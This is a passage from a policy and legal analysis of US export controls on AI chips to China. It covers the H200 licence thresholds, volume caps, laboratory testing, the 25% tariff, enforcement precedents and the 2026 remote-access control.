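The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The maker adds up the bandwidth of all the DRAM connected to the chip, including high-bandwidth memory inside the package and graphics memory outside it. If the chip reaches some of this memory through its links to other chips, the maker must count that traffic either as DRAM bandwidth or as link speed.

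The figures below are calculated from the makers' ratings, except for the B200's TPP, which is National Law Review's estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the limit | Memory bandwidth | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 GB/s | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 GB/s | 123% |

The H200 is well under the TPP limit of 21,000, but the MI325X is only just under it. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307.4 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP 82 below the limit. Raising its peak clock speed from 2,100 to 2,109 megahertz would put it over. BIS names the MI325X as an example of an eligible chip, so it probably chose the limit to include it. That would reverse the case of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit a threshold.

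BIS set no limit on performance density or link speed in this rule. But applicants must report link speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, so BIS can still consider them when it decides.

### Supply and volume

To get case-by-case review for a chip that meets both thresholds, the applicant has to show that its exports won't delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also has to show that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users.

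These conditions are easier to meet with existing stock than with new production. In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it planned to fill their first orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). It also planned to add production capacity and take orders for it from the second quarter of 2026. But the H200 uses a manufacturing process closely related to the one used for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and in August 2026 Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints. BIS doesn't explain how to tell whether a foundry would otherwise have used the same capacity for US customers, so Nvidia would have had to make its own case that the foundry would not.

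BIS also caps the volume. The total TPP of a product that a company exports to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP of that product it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The US count starts with the first commercial US shipment and ends when the company applies. A company that has shipped 400,000 units in the United States can therefore export up to 200,000. If it ships another 100,000 there, it can apply to export 50,000 more. The cap stops rising once US customers switch to newer chips.

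It is less clear whether the cap applies to each license or to all of them together. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a limit on chips "exported under the license". On that reading, a company with ten licenses could export up to the full 50% under each one. BIS's text refers to the total exported to China or Macau, which fits a single cap better. A single cap would also make more sense as a way to limit China's computing power.

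### Customer checks

The applicant has to confirm that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that the sale doesn't involve a company on BIS's Entity List, its main list of restricted organizations. The applicant also has to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company such as Alibaba might have to give a US agency much of its customer list.

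Another condition could affect how Chinese companies release AI models. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power can't transfer the weights (trained parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the license application. Read literally, this might stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of any Qwen models it trains on licensed H200s. BIS may not regard someone who downloads a public model as an "end user", but the rule is unclear on this.

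Companies had some chance to influence the license conditions. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, explained their position on a call with US agencies. This account is from a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony, and it is unclear whether the government accepted any of the edits. The department defended discussing proposed conditions with applicants as a longstanding practice. The practice also helps it avoid issuing licenses with terms that buyers can't accept.

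The checks depend heavily on what buyers disclose. Khaleej Times also mentions a report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. The article doesn't explain how the university got them, so they may not have come from a licensed sale.

### Laboratory testing and the 25% charge

Chipmakers normally calculate their own products' TPP, and nobody checks the result before export. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a representative sample that it picks from each batch.

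The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

Memory capacity is easy to check, but TPP is harder because it is a theoretical maximum. If an MI325X ran at 80% of its rated speed in a test, that wouldn't prove its TPP was below 21,000. The laboratory would also need to check how many processing units were active and whether anyone could raise the clock limit. BIS doesn't prescribe a method, so two laboratories could examine the same chip differently.

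Testing also gives the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before it can export them. As Flanagan and colleagues explain, a presidential proclamation that took effect the same day as the rule put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, unless they help build up the US technology supply chain. Nvidia could avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but its application would then face a presumption of denial.

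An import tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% payment the government sought on H20 sales, because the bans on license fees and export taxes don't cover import tariffs. A challenger could still argue that this tariff works like an export tax, because the chips enter the country only so that they can be exported.

Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and didn't expect to. On a chip with an import value of $20,000, the tariff would cost the company $5,000.

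### Could a new chip made for China qualify?

In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the new policy to chips that were "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". Taken literally, this excludes any chip launched after the rule was published on January 15, 2026, however weak the chip is.

But the part of the rule that amends the EAR doesn't include that date. It requires the applicant to report how many units it has shipped to US customers and to stay within the 50% cap. Flanagan and colleagues also describe the requirement as current availability in the United States, without a cutoff date.

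| Product | Under the summary | Under the amended EAR |
|---|---|---|
| New chip sold only in China | Not eligible | Not eligible, because half of zero US sales is zero |
| New chip sold in both countries | Not eligible | Eligible, up to half of its US volume |
| Down-rated version of a chip already sold in the United States | Probably not eligible | Depends on whether BIS regards it as the same product |

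BIS's text is unclear on whether a down-rated version counts as a new product. BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and power consumption, so a version with lower figures would seem to be a new product with no US sales. But BIS also asks applicants to explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, which suggests a small change doesn't make it a different product.

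A company could reasonably rely on the amended EAR, since a summary doesn't change the regulations. But even if that argument succeeded, BIS would only review the company's application case by case, and could still deny it.

The rule therefore gives companies little reason to design a chip for China. The best candidate for export is an older chip that US customers have already bought in large numbers. A company could launch in both countries a new chip that falls just under the limits, but it would have trouble selling many in the United States, where customers can buy a B300 with more than twice the TPP.

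### The B30A

In August 2025, Nvidia repeated its request to sell a newer chip, a modified Blackwell, in China, Fortune reported. Its proposed B30A was essentially half a B300. It would have had a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second and, based on National Law Review's estimate for the B300, a TPP of about 27,000.

In November 2025, the press reported that the White House had told other agencies it wouldn't allow the B30A. Nvidia was reportedly trying to change the design, but it couldn't have known how much to change it because the government had not yet published the 21,000 limit. A year later, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the administration had never agreed to Blackwell sales to China.

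The January thresholds would also have excluded the B30A, but only because of its 4-bit arithmetic. The B30A is half a B300, with a TPP of about 18,000 at 8 bits, and its memory bandwidth is well below the limit. Nvidia could have met both thresholds by slowing the 4-bit arithmetic by a little over 22%. The B30A would still have been ineligible if sold only in China, because it would have had no US sales to count toward the volume cap.

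### Approvals, imports and deliveries

Nvidia received its first H200 licenses in February 2026, covering what it called "small amounts" for specific customers. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

BIS later approved much larger quantities. By May 11, it had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November, and Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) summarized them. The 50% cap may explain part of the reduction if it covers all of a company's licenses together, because the two companies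 would then have needed US shipments of about 6.8 million chips for the full request to fit under it.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The January rule excludes companies on BIS's lists and military end users as BIS defines them, but it doesn't automatically exclude companies on the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve these sales without breaking its rule.

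Accounts differ on how BIS reached its decisions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Under Secretary Kessler had pressured staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia described a process that took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions. Both accounts could be true if the agencies spent months on the conditions and then hurried individual applications. Either way, another chipmaker shouldn't assume that BIS would handle its application at the same speed.

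Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). BIS was still approving new buyers, and Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld wrote the same day that a unit of the telecom equipment maker ZTE was among the latest.

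The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic chips. The day after Trump's announcement, Semafor's *China to allow limited imports of advanced Nvidia chip* (2025) reported that China was likely to limit imports. The government reportedly refused them at first, except in special cases such as university research. In July 2026, officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favor Chinese processors for inference.

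In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy under US licenses had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is one of the few places that suit both governments. It is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR, so exports there can get case-by-case review.

By the autumn, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

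| Quantity | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD, up to May 11 | More than 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS, up to May 11 | 879,868 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| H200s China might let in, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In the quarter to July 26, its shipments to China under the H200 licenses came to less than 1% of its $89 billion in data center revenue. It forecast no such revenue from China for the following quarter, but sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, about 2% of that quarter's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia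 stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that Nvidia didn't give a separate figure for that chip.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's normal price. So Nvidia probably hadn't recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

On November 17, Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent. The decision appears to have been the company's own. Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped despite its existing approvals. BIS had just announced its remote access rule, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.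 Nvidia was under heavy political scrutiny and formed a board committee on national security and export controls at the same time. The tariff and China's import limits also gave it commercial reasons to stop.

### What a license settles

Under a license, the US government allows a particular buyer to receive a stated number of chips on stated conditions. If the company has described its chip accurately, the license also makes some classification questions irrelevant to that sale, such as whether the chip belongs in 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

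BIS can revoke a license, and neither the customer nor its government has to accept the chips. Nvidia concluded in August that it couldn't deliver a competitive data center product for wide distribution in China with approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

The two governments' demands can conflict. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US controls required. A Chinese agency has also endorsed efficiency standards for data center chips, based on computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. A chip like the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory, would score badly on the bandwidth measure. China could therefore reject a down-rated chip for being too weak, while it limits imports of the H200 to avoid relying on US technology.

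Chinese companies have shown more interest in a weaker product that needs no such license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to a report cited by CNA. That is more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. However, some of the orders may not be delivered, and China could restrict these cards too.

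## Legal exposure when the regulator reads a rule differently

A company that ships a chip without a license because it thinks it doesn't need one takes the risk that BIS disagrees. If BIS is right, the company has broken the law even if it read the rule honestly and its lawyers agreed. Its honesty still affects whether anyone can go to prison and how much the company has to pay.

### Civil and criminal liability

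BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company meant to break the rules. When it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025, it warned exporters that they could be liable on a "strict liability basis", according to Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule*. A federal appeals court had already held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under an earlier export law without showing that the exporter knew of the violation.

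Some license requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge", but this means knowledge of the facts, not of the law. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer this awareness if a company ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller that knows its Frankfurt customer has a Chinese parent has the necessary knowledge, even if it believes the rule exempts subsidiaries. A 3A090 chip sold to Shenzhen needs a license whether or not its maker realizes that the chip falls under 3A090.

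To win a criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was willful. They generally have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew which section it violated. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

| What happened | Civil liability | Criminal liability |
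|---|---|---|
| An engineer miscalculates the TPP of a chip the company sells in China | Yes | No |
| The company sincerely adopts a reading that turns out to be wrong | Yes | Unlikely |
| The company believes it needs a license and disguises the sale | Yes | Likely |

### Penalties and self-disclosure

The maximum civil penalty is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Compute Law Blog puts the fixed amount at $374,474 per violation. If chips sell for $25,000 each, twice the transaction value exceeds the fixed amount once a shipment contains eight chips. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or ban it from exporting, which could hurt a chipmaker with mostly foreign customers more than a fine.

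BIS's penalty guidelines set a starting point below the maximum for most cases. Under the version BIS adopted in September 2024, the starting point for an unlicensed shipment worth $10 million would be:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

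BIS then adjusts the starting penalty for factors such as cooperation, harm and the quality of the company's compliance program. The 2024 amendments removed a cap that had kept the starting penalty lower in some ordinary cases, and made failure to disclose a significant violation a reason for a higher penalty, according to Mondaq's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process And Penalty Guidelines*. BIS also gives a company credit for reporting someone else's violation if the report leads to enforcement, so a chipmaker that reads a rule aggressively has to consider what its competitors and distributors might tell BIS.

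A company that documents its own classification can still face civil liability, but the record can help it show that its mistake was neither willful nor egregious. However, a memo with the conclusion that "BIS would probably disagree" is good evidence that the company knew it was taking a chance. An official BIS classification would protect the company much better, as long as the company described the chip accurately.

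A company that discovers a mistake must also comply with General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from selling, financing, using, storing or servicing an item they know was part of a violation. The chipmaker might have to stop repairing the chips, and its customers might have to stop using them. Since the 2024 amendments, anyone who learns of a violation can notify BIS's enforcement office and ask for permission to continue, even if someone else committed it.

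### *Lachman*: a vague term can still be enforceable

*United States v. Lachman* (2004) concerned the meaning of "specially designed". The defendants, executives and companies connected with the Maine manufacturer Fiber Materials, sold an Indian defense laboratory equipment for a hot isostatic press in the 1980s. Such presses use heat and pressure to make strong materials, including some for missiles. Presses above a certain size needed a license, and so did controls "specially designed" for them. The defendants supplied a small press that needed no license, with a control panel that could also run a larger press.

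A jury convicted the defendants in 1995, but the trial judge later acquitted them because he found the phrase "specially designed" too vague. The appeals court reversed the acquittals. It rejected the argument that the phrase meant designed exclusively for a controlled press, and noted that the defendants could have asked the Commerce Department if they were unsure. It also gave no weight to what officials had privately understood the phrase to mean.

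The closest equivalent in 3A090 is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". After *Lachman*, the maker of a workstation card would have trouble arguing that the phrase is too vague to enforce, or that it covers only cards with no other use. But the court interpreted the words itself and didn't hold that an agency's reading always wins, so a card's maker could still persuade a court that its own reading is better. The defendants were also unsympathetic, because a jury had already found that they knowingly broke the rules.

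### *Pulungan*: an unpublished decision can't prove intent

Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a license. The State Department, which controls weapons exports under separate rules, had decided that this model was "manufactured to military specifications" and therefore required a license, but it hadn't published the decision. A jury convicted Pulungan, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

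The appeals court reversed the conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) because the government hadn't proved that Pulungan knew the scopes needed a license. He had lied about their destination, but apparently because he wrongly believed the United States had an arms embargo on Indonesia. The court also sharply criticized the government for relying on an unpublished decision by an unnamed official and claiming that no judge could review it.

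A chipmaker could cite *Pulungan* if prosecutors charged it with violating a limit that BIS had never published, such as a memory limit in a letter to a competitor. The case wouldn't help the company that received the letter, which knows what BIS requires. It would also be little help against a civil penalty, since BIS doesn't have to prove intent. The thresholds in 3A090 are public, so a company that miscalculated its TPP couldn't claim the rule was secret.

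### Seagate: an open and mistaken reading

In August 2020, BIS expanded its rule on foreign-made products to stop Huawei from getting goods made with certain US technology or equipment. The hard drive maker Seagate concluded that its drives were outside the rule and kept selling them to Huawei, while its two competitors stopped. According to BIS, Seagate should have considered its whole manufacturing process but considered only the last stage.

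Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, over 13 months. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, accept three audits and face a ban on exporting if it broke the agreement. BIS said the penalty was more than double its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales, but it was still far below the theoretical maximum of about $2.2 billion. Seagate said it had believed at the time it was complying with the law.

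The Seagate case concerned whether US rules covered the company's drives at all, not how to classify them, but a chipmaker with an unusual reading of 3A090 would face the same kind of risk. BIS penalized Seagate even though it had sold the drives openly. Seagate's reading also looked less reasonable because its competitors had stopped selling, and a chipmaker would have the same problem if everyone else with a similar product were applying for licenses. Because Seagate settled, no court decided whether BIS's interpretation was correct. A company in Seagate's position may settle even if it has a good argument, since BIS also decides on its future licenses.

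### The requirement that moved

Seagate misread a new rule that BIS was enforcing. Companies had the opposite problem in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, even though the rule was still in the EAR. The dispute concerned sales of advanced chips to companies outside China whose parent companies are Chinese.

The "headquartered in" test had required a license for these sales since 2023, under section 744.23(a)(3). For chips in 3A090.a, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to section 742.6 and merged it into the worldwide license requirement. A company that wanted to sell Nvidia's B200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could then reason as follows:

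1. Section 744.23 no longer covers the B200.
2. The only text that requires a license for this sale is the part of section 742.6 that the Diffusion Rule added.
3. BIS isn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so the company can make the sale.

BIS rejected this in guidance released on Sunday, May 31, 2026. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, which had only moved it (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule therefore did not apply to sales involving companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

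BIS's reading fits the export controls as a whole better. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that the Diffusion Rule had left the license requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b in section 744.23. On the company's reading, the Singapore subsidiary would have needed a license for one of these weaker chips but not for a B200. A careful exporter should have noticed this and asked BIS.

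But BIS had also made the mistake easy. Even specialists described its 2025 announcement differently. Rosenbaum and Levitt call it a decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, while Crowell & Moring say it covered the rule's "new compliance requirements", which fits BIS's later explanation better. Greenberg Traurig warned of "inadvertent violations due to industry-wide confusion". Some officials apparently weren't sure either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that they feared Chinese companies had bought the chips *legally* through foreign subsidiaries, a view that BIS's guidance contradicted.

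On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this meant that the entire Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, including its worldwide license requirement. GAO couldn't make BIS enforce the Diffusion Rule. But the limitation period for export violations is five years, so a company that shipped chips in June 2025 had to consider that a different administration might enforce the rule against it until June 2030.

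In its May guidance, BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". According to Baker McKenzie, this seems to protect the operators from General Prohibition 10, though BIS didn't define "bona fide operator". BIS offered no similar relief to the companies that had sold the chips, and referred them to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure.

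### The November 2026 control on remote access

In the same guidance, BIS didn't settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. For years, many companies had assumed renting was allowed. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips partly because data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

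BIS restricted this business with the data center control in section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. National Law Review estimates that renting a Chinese company 223 of Nvidia's B300s would exceed the control's limit of 12 million TPP. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between sites if it runs the sites as one system.

An exporter also can't avoid knowledge by not asking. It has to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Holland & Knight note that the control may also cover a data center with no Chinese customers, if one of its customers trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

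If a data center starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies a year after the sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the data center's operator needs a license. An exporter that sells chips without a license must warn the buyer about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

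Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online stores, are exempt from the control if the exporter reports them to BIS. National Law Review notes that the control also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country hasn't been exported.

### Had the 2023 rule always covered renting?

Exporters could prepare for the new control, but BIS also reinterpreted the old one. It wrote in the preamble to the November rule that section 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited only to" sales where the Chinese company receives or directly uses the hardware. Since 2023, the section has covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reads "for" to include exports on the entity's behalf, such as when the entity paid for the chips or rents more than half of a data center's computing power. It told companies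 that had violated the requirement to voluntarily disclose the violations.

The 50% test and the new limit of 12 million TPP can lead to opposite results. The table assumes data centers in Germany owned by a German company, and a TPP of 15,824 for each H100.

| Data center | TPP rented to Chinese companies | License under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it | License under the 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
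| 100 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company | 1.6 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s, 60% rented to one Chinese company | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s, 10% rented to one Chinese company | 15.8 million | No | Yes |

The exporter would also have to know about the rental when it ships the chips. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 40% of a data center, neither would be its primary user, so the answer under the older control would depend on whether BIS adds their shares together.

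Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". The law firms' objections, along with some evidence from BIS's own record, are as follows.

National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule didn't expressly include computing services. BIS can answer that "for" is broader than "to", and that a data center built entirely for one Chinese customer is "for" that customer in ordinary English. This is a fair point about the clearest cases, but it doesn't explain where the 50% test came from. A company couldn't have worked out from the phrase "for an entity" that 51% was too much and 49% was acceptable.

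BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that US controls therefore didn't prevent data centers from serving restricted countries remotely. BIS could best reply that its advice concerned the company providing the service, while section 744.23 concerns the company shipping the hardware. Sending a chip to Germany is an export even if renting it out might not be. The two positions can be consistent, but an exporter could hardly have guessed that BIS combined them this way.

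In the 2023 rule, BIS asked for public comments on how it might deal with Chinese customers' use of cloud services. According to WilmerHale, BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. These requests make it hard to believe that BIS thought the 2023 rule had already dealt with remote access. They don't prove that BIS lacked authority, because an agency might want clearer or wider powers even if it already has some.

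When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued a policy statement about advanced chips and AI training, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. BIS warned that selling chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers could require a license, but connected this to military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. BIS had an obvious opportunity to say that every sale for a data center's main Chinese customer already needed a license, if that was its view, but it did not.

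BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, partly supports its position. The rule required buyers to prevent unauthorized remote access, so exporters knew by then that BIS cared about who used the chips. But that requirement was a condition for particular licenses to China. The rule didn't state that a company selling to a German data center already needed a license because of the data center's customers.

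The Bureau of Industry and Security also called its new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones didn't go as far. On balance, the bureau's reading of the rule is plausible for a data center that a Chinese company secretly paid for or reserved in full before the chips shipped, but weak as a general account of what the rule had meant since 2023.

### Should good-faith reliance be a defense?

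Companies now have to decide whether to disclose past sales they thought were legal. A company that discloses gets a lower starting point for any penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence and may seem to accept BIS's interpretation. A data center that applies for a license by February may also reveal its suppliers' past sales. WilmerHale adds that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition those licenses would cover.

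Courts already offer some protection. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule but canceled a $25,000 fine because the agency hadn't given General Electric fair warning of that reading. The decision rested on the constitutional right to due process, so a chip exporter should be able to make the same argument even though export controls are exempt from much of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that relied on BIS's 2009 advice would have a good case, though Seagate would have had a weaker one because it had no comparable statement from BIS.

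The main argument against a broader defense is that it would reward companies for not asking BIS. If honest mistakes carried no penalty, a chipmaker could get a favorable opinion from its lawyers, avoid contacting BIS and keep the profits from every sale made before BIS objected. BIS also can't take back computing power that a customer has already used. These are strong reasons to keep strict liability for mistakes that a company could have avoided, such as a wrong TPP calculation.

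They are much weaker when BIS caused the mistake. Fining a company for relying on BIS's public advice doesn't encourage it to read the rules more carefully, and it may teach companies to distrust all BIS guidance, including guidance that would help them comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a related concern in January 2024, when it told BIS that "reasonable parties can differ" about license requirements. It also asked whether BIS would take into account how hard it can be to identify a company's headquarters, since BIS hadn't made clear whether "headquarters" meant the place of incorporation or something more complicated.

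A reasonable compromise would be to waive the penalty but not the license requirement. The company would have to show that BIS's public statements supported its reading, that it had written down its reasons before the sale, and that it stopped such sales once BIS published a different view. It would still need a license for later sales and might have to help trace the chips. BIS could add this to its penalty guidelines, which would help more than a defense in court because most companies settle.

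Under that test, many sellers to data centers with Chinese customers would owe no penalties for sales before November 2026, unless they knew that a Chinese company was secretly behind the purchase. Sellers to Chinese subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026 would have a weaker defense. They could point to BIS's announcement, but they would have to explain why they thought BIS had lifted controls on the most powerful chips while keeping them on weaker ones.

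## Planning and paying for a product that may lose its market

A company can classify its chip correctly, owe no penalties and still lose most of what it spent, because it pays for the design and inventory long before it knows how long it will be allowed to sell the chip. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia warned investors that new export controls may cover a product by the time it is ready for market, citing the H20 as an example.

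### How long the rules lasted

| Rule or policy | Chip | When the chip followed | How long the market stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 thresholds | A800 | In production at about the same time | Just over 12 months |
| October 2023 thresholds | H20 | First orders in early 2024 | Almost 18 months |
| January 2026 license review policy | H200 | Already on sale elsewhere; first licenses in February | 10 months, until Nvidia stopped shipping |

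Nvidia could use these openings because it was adapting chips it already made. It introduced the RTX 4090 D about ten weeks after the October 2023 rule, and the RTX 5090 D V2 about four months after the April 2025 letter. A new processor usually takes two years or more from early design to volume production. If Nvidia had started designing a new chip for China when BIS published the 2023 thresholds, the chip probably wouldn't have been ready to sell until after the April 2025 letter.

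Manufacturing takes time too. Nvidia has sometimes had to wait more than 12 months for supplies, and it can't cancel some of its orders. A firm that orders a year ahead and plans to sell a chip for two years needs export rules to stay the same for three years.

The published thresholds have been in place from October 2023 to December 2026. Nvidia lost the H20's market because of a letter from BIS. A smaller chipmaker that hasn't received such a letter has therefore had a more stable rule, but it can't be sure BIS won't restrict its product once it sells well.

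Sales outside China can also be uncertain. According to Nvidia, the government told the company in July 2023 that it also needed licenses to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East.

### Reusing a die or designing a new one

The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a chip for a 5-nanometer process costs about $540 million. A company that reuses an existing die avoids most of that expense, but it still has to test the new version, adapt the software and perhaps redesign the package.

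Reuse also keeps the stock flexible if the company waits until the factory has made the dies before disabling cores. If the Chinese market closes, the company can turn any dies it has not yet limited into the full-strength product, but it can sell permanently limited dies only as the weaker chip. Since BIS is more likely to trust a permanent limit, the best compromise is often to apply one as close to shipment as possible.

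Down-rating a chip wastes silicon. The H20's die is as large as the H100's but delivers only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). When factory capacity is short, each H20 Nvidia makes may take the place of a stronger chip it could have sold, unless the H20's die had too many defects to become an H100.

A purpose-built die can avoid some of this waste, but the company has to sell enough chips to pay for it. If the die costs $500 million to develop and saves $500 per chip, the company recovers the development cost after selling a million chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved fewer than 900,000 H200s and MI325Xs combined for China. A new die therefore makes most sense if the company can also sell it in other countries.

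Nvidia took the cheaper approach with the B30A. Because it based the chip on the B300, the company could keep reworking it to seek US approval, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Nightmare Isn't Over Yet* described, without risking money on a die it could sell only in China.

### How much design margin to leave

Nvidia left margins of only about 1% under the thresholds for the RTX 5090 D, 1.4% for the H20 and 3.5% for the L2. A larger margin protects a company if BIS measures the chip differently than the company did. For the RTX 5090 D, counting the scaling factors in Nvidia's 4-bit format would raise the TPP by 12.5%, so a margin of about 11% would have kept the chip under the threshold either way.

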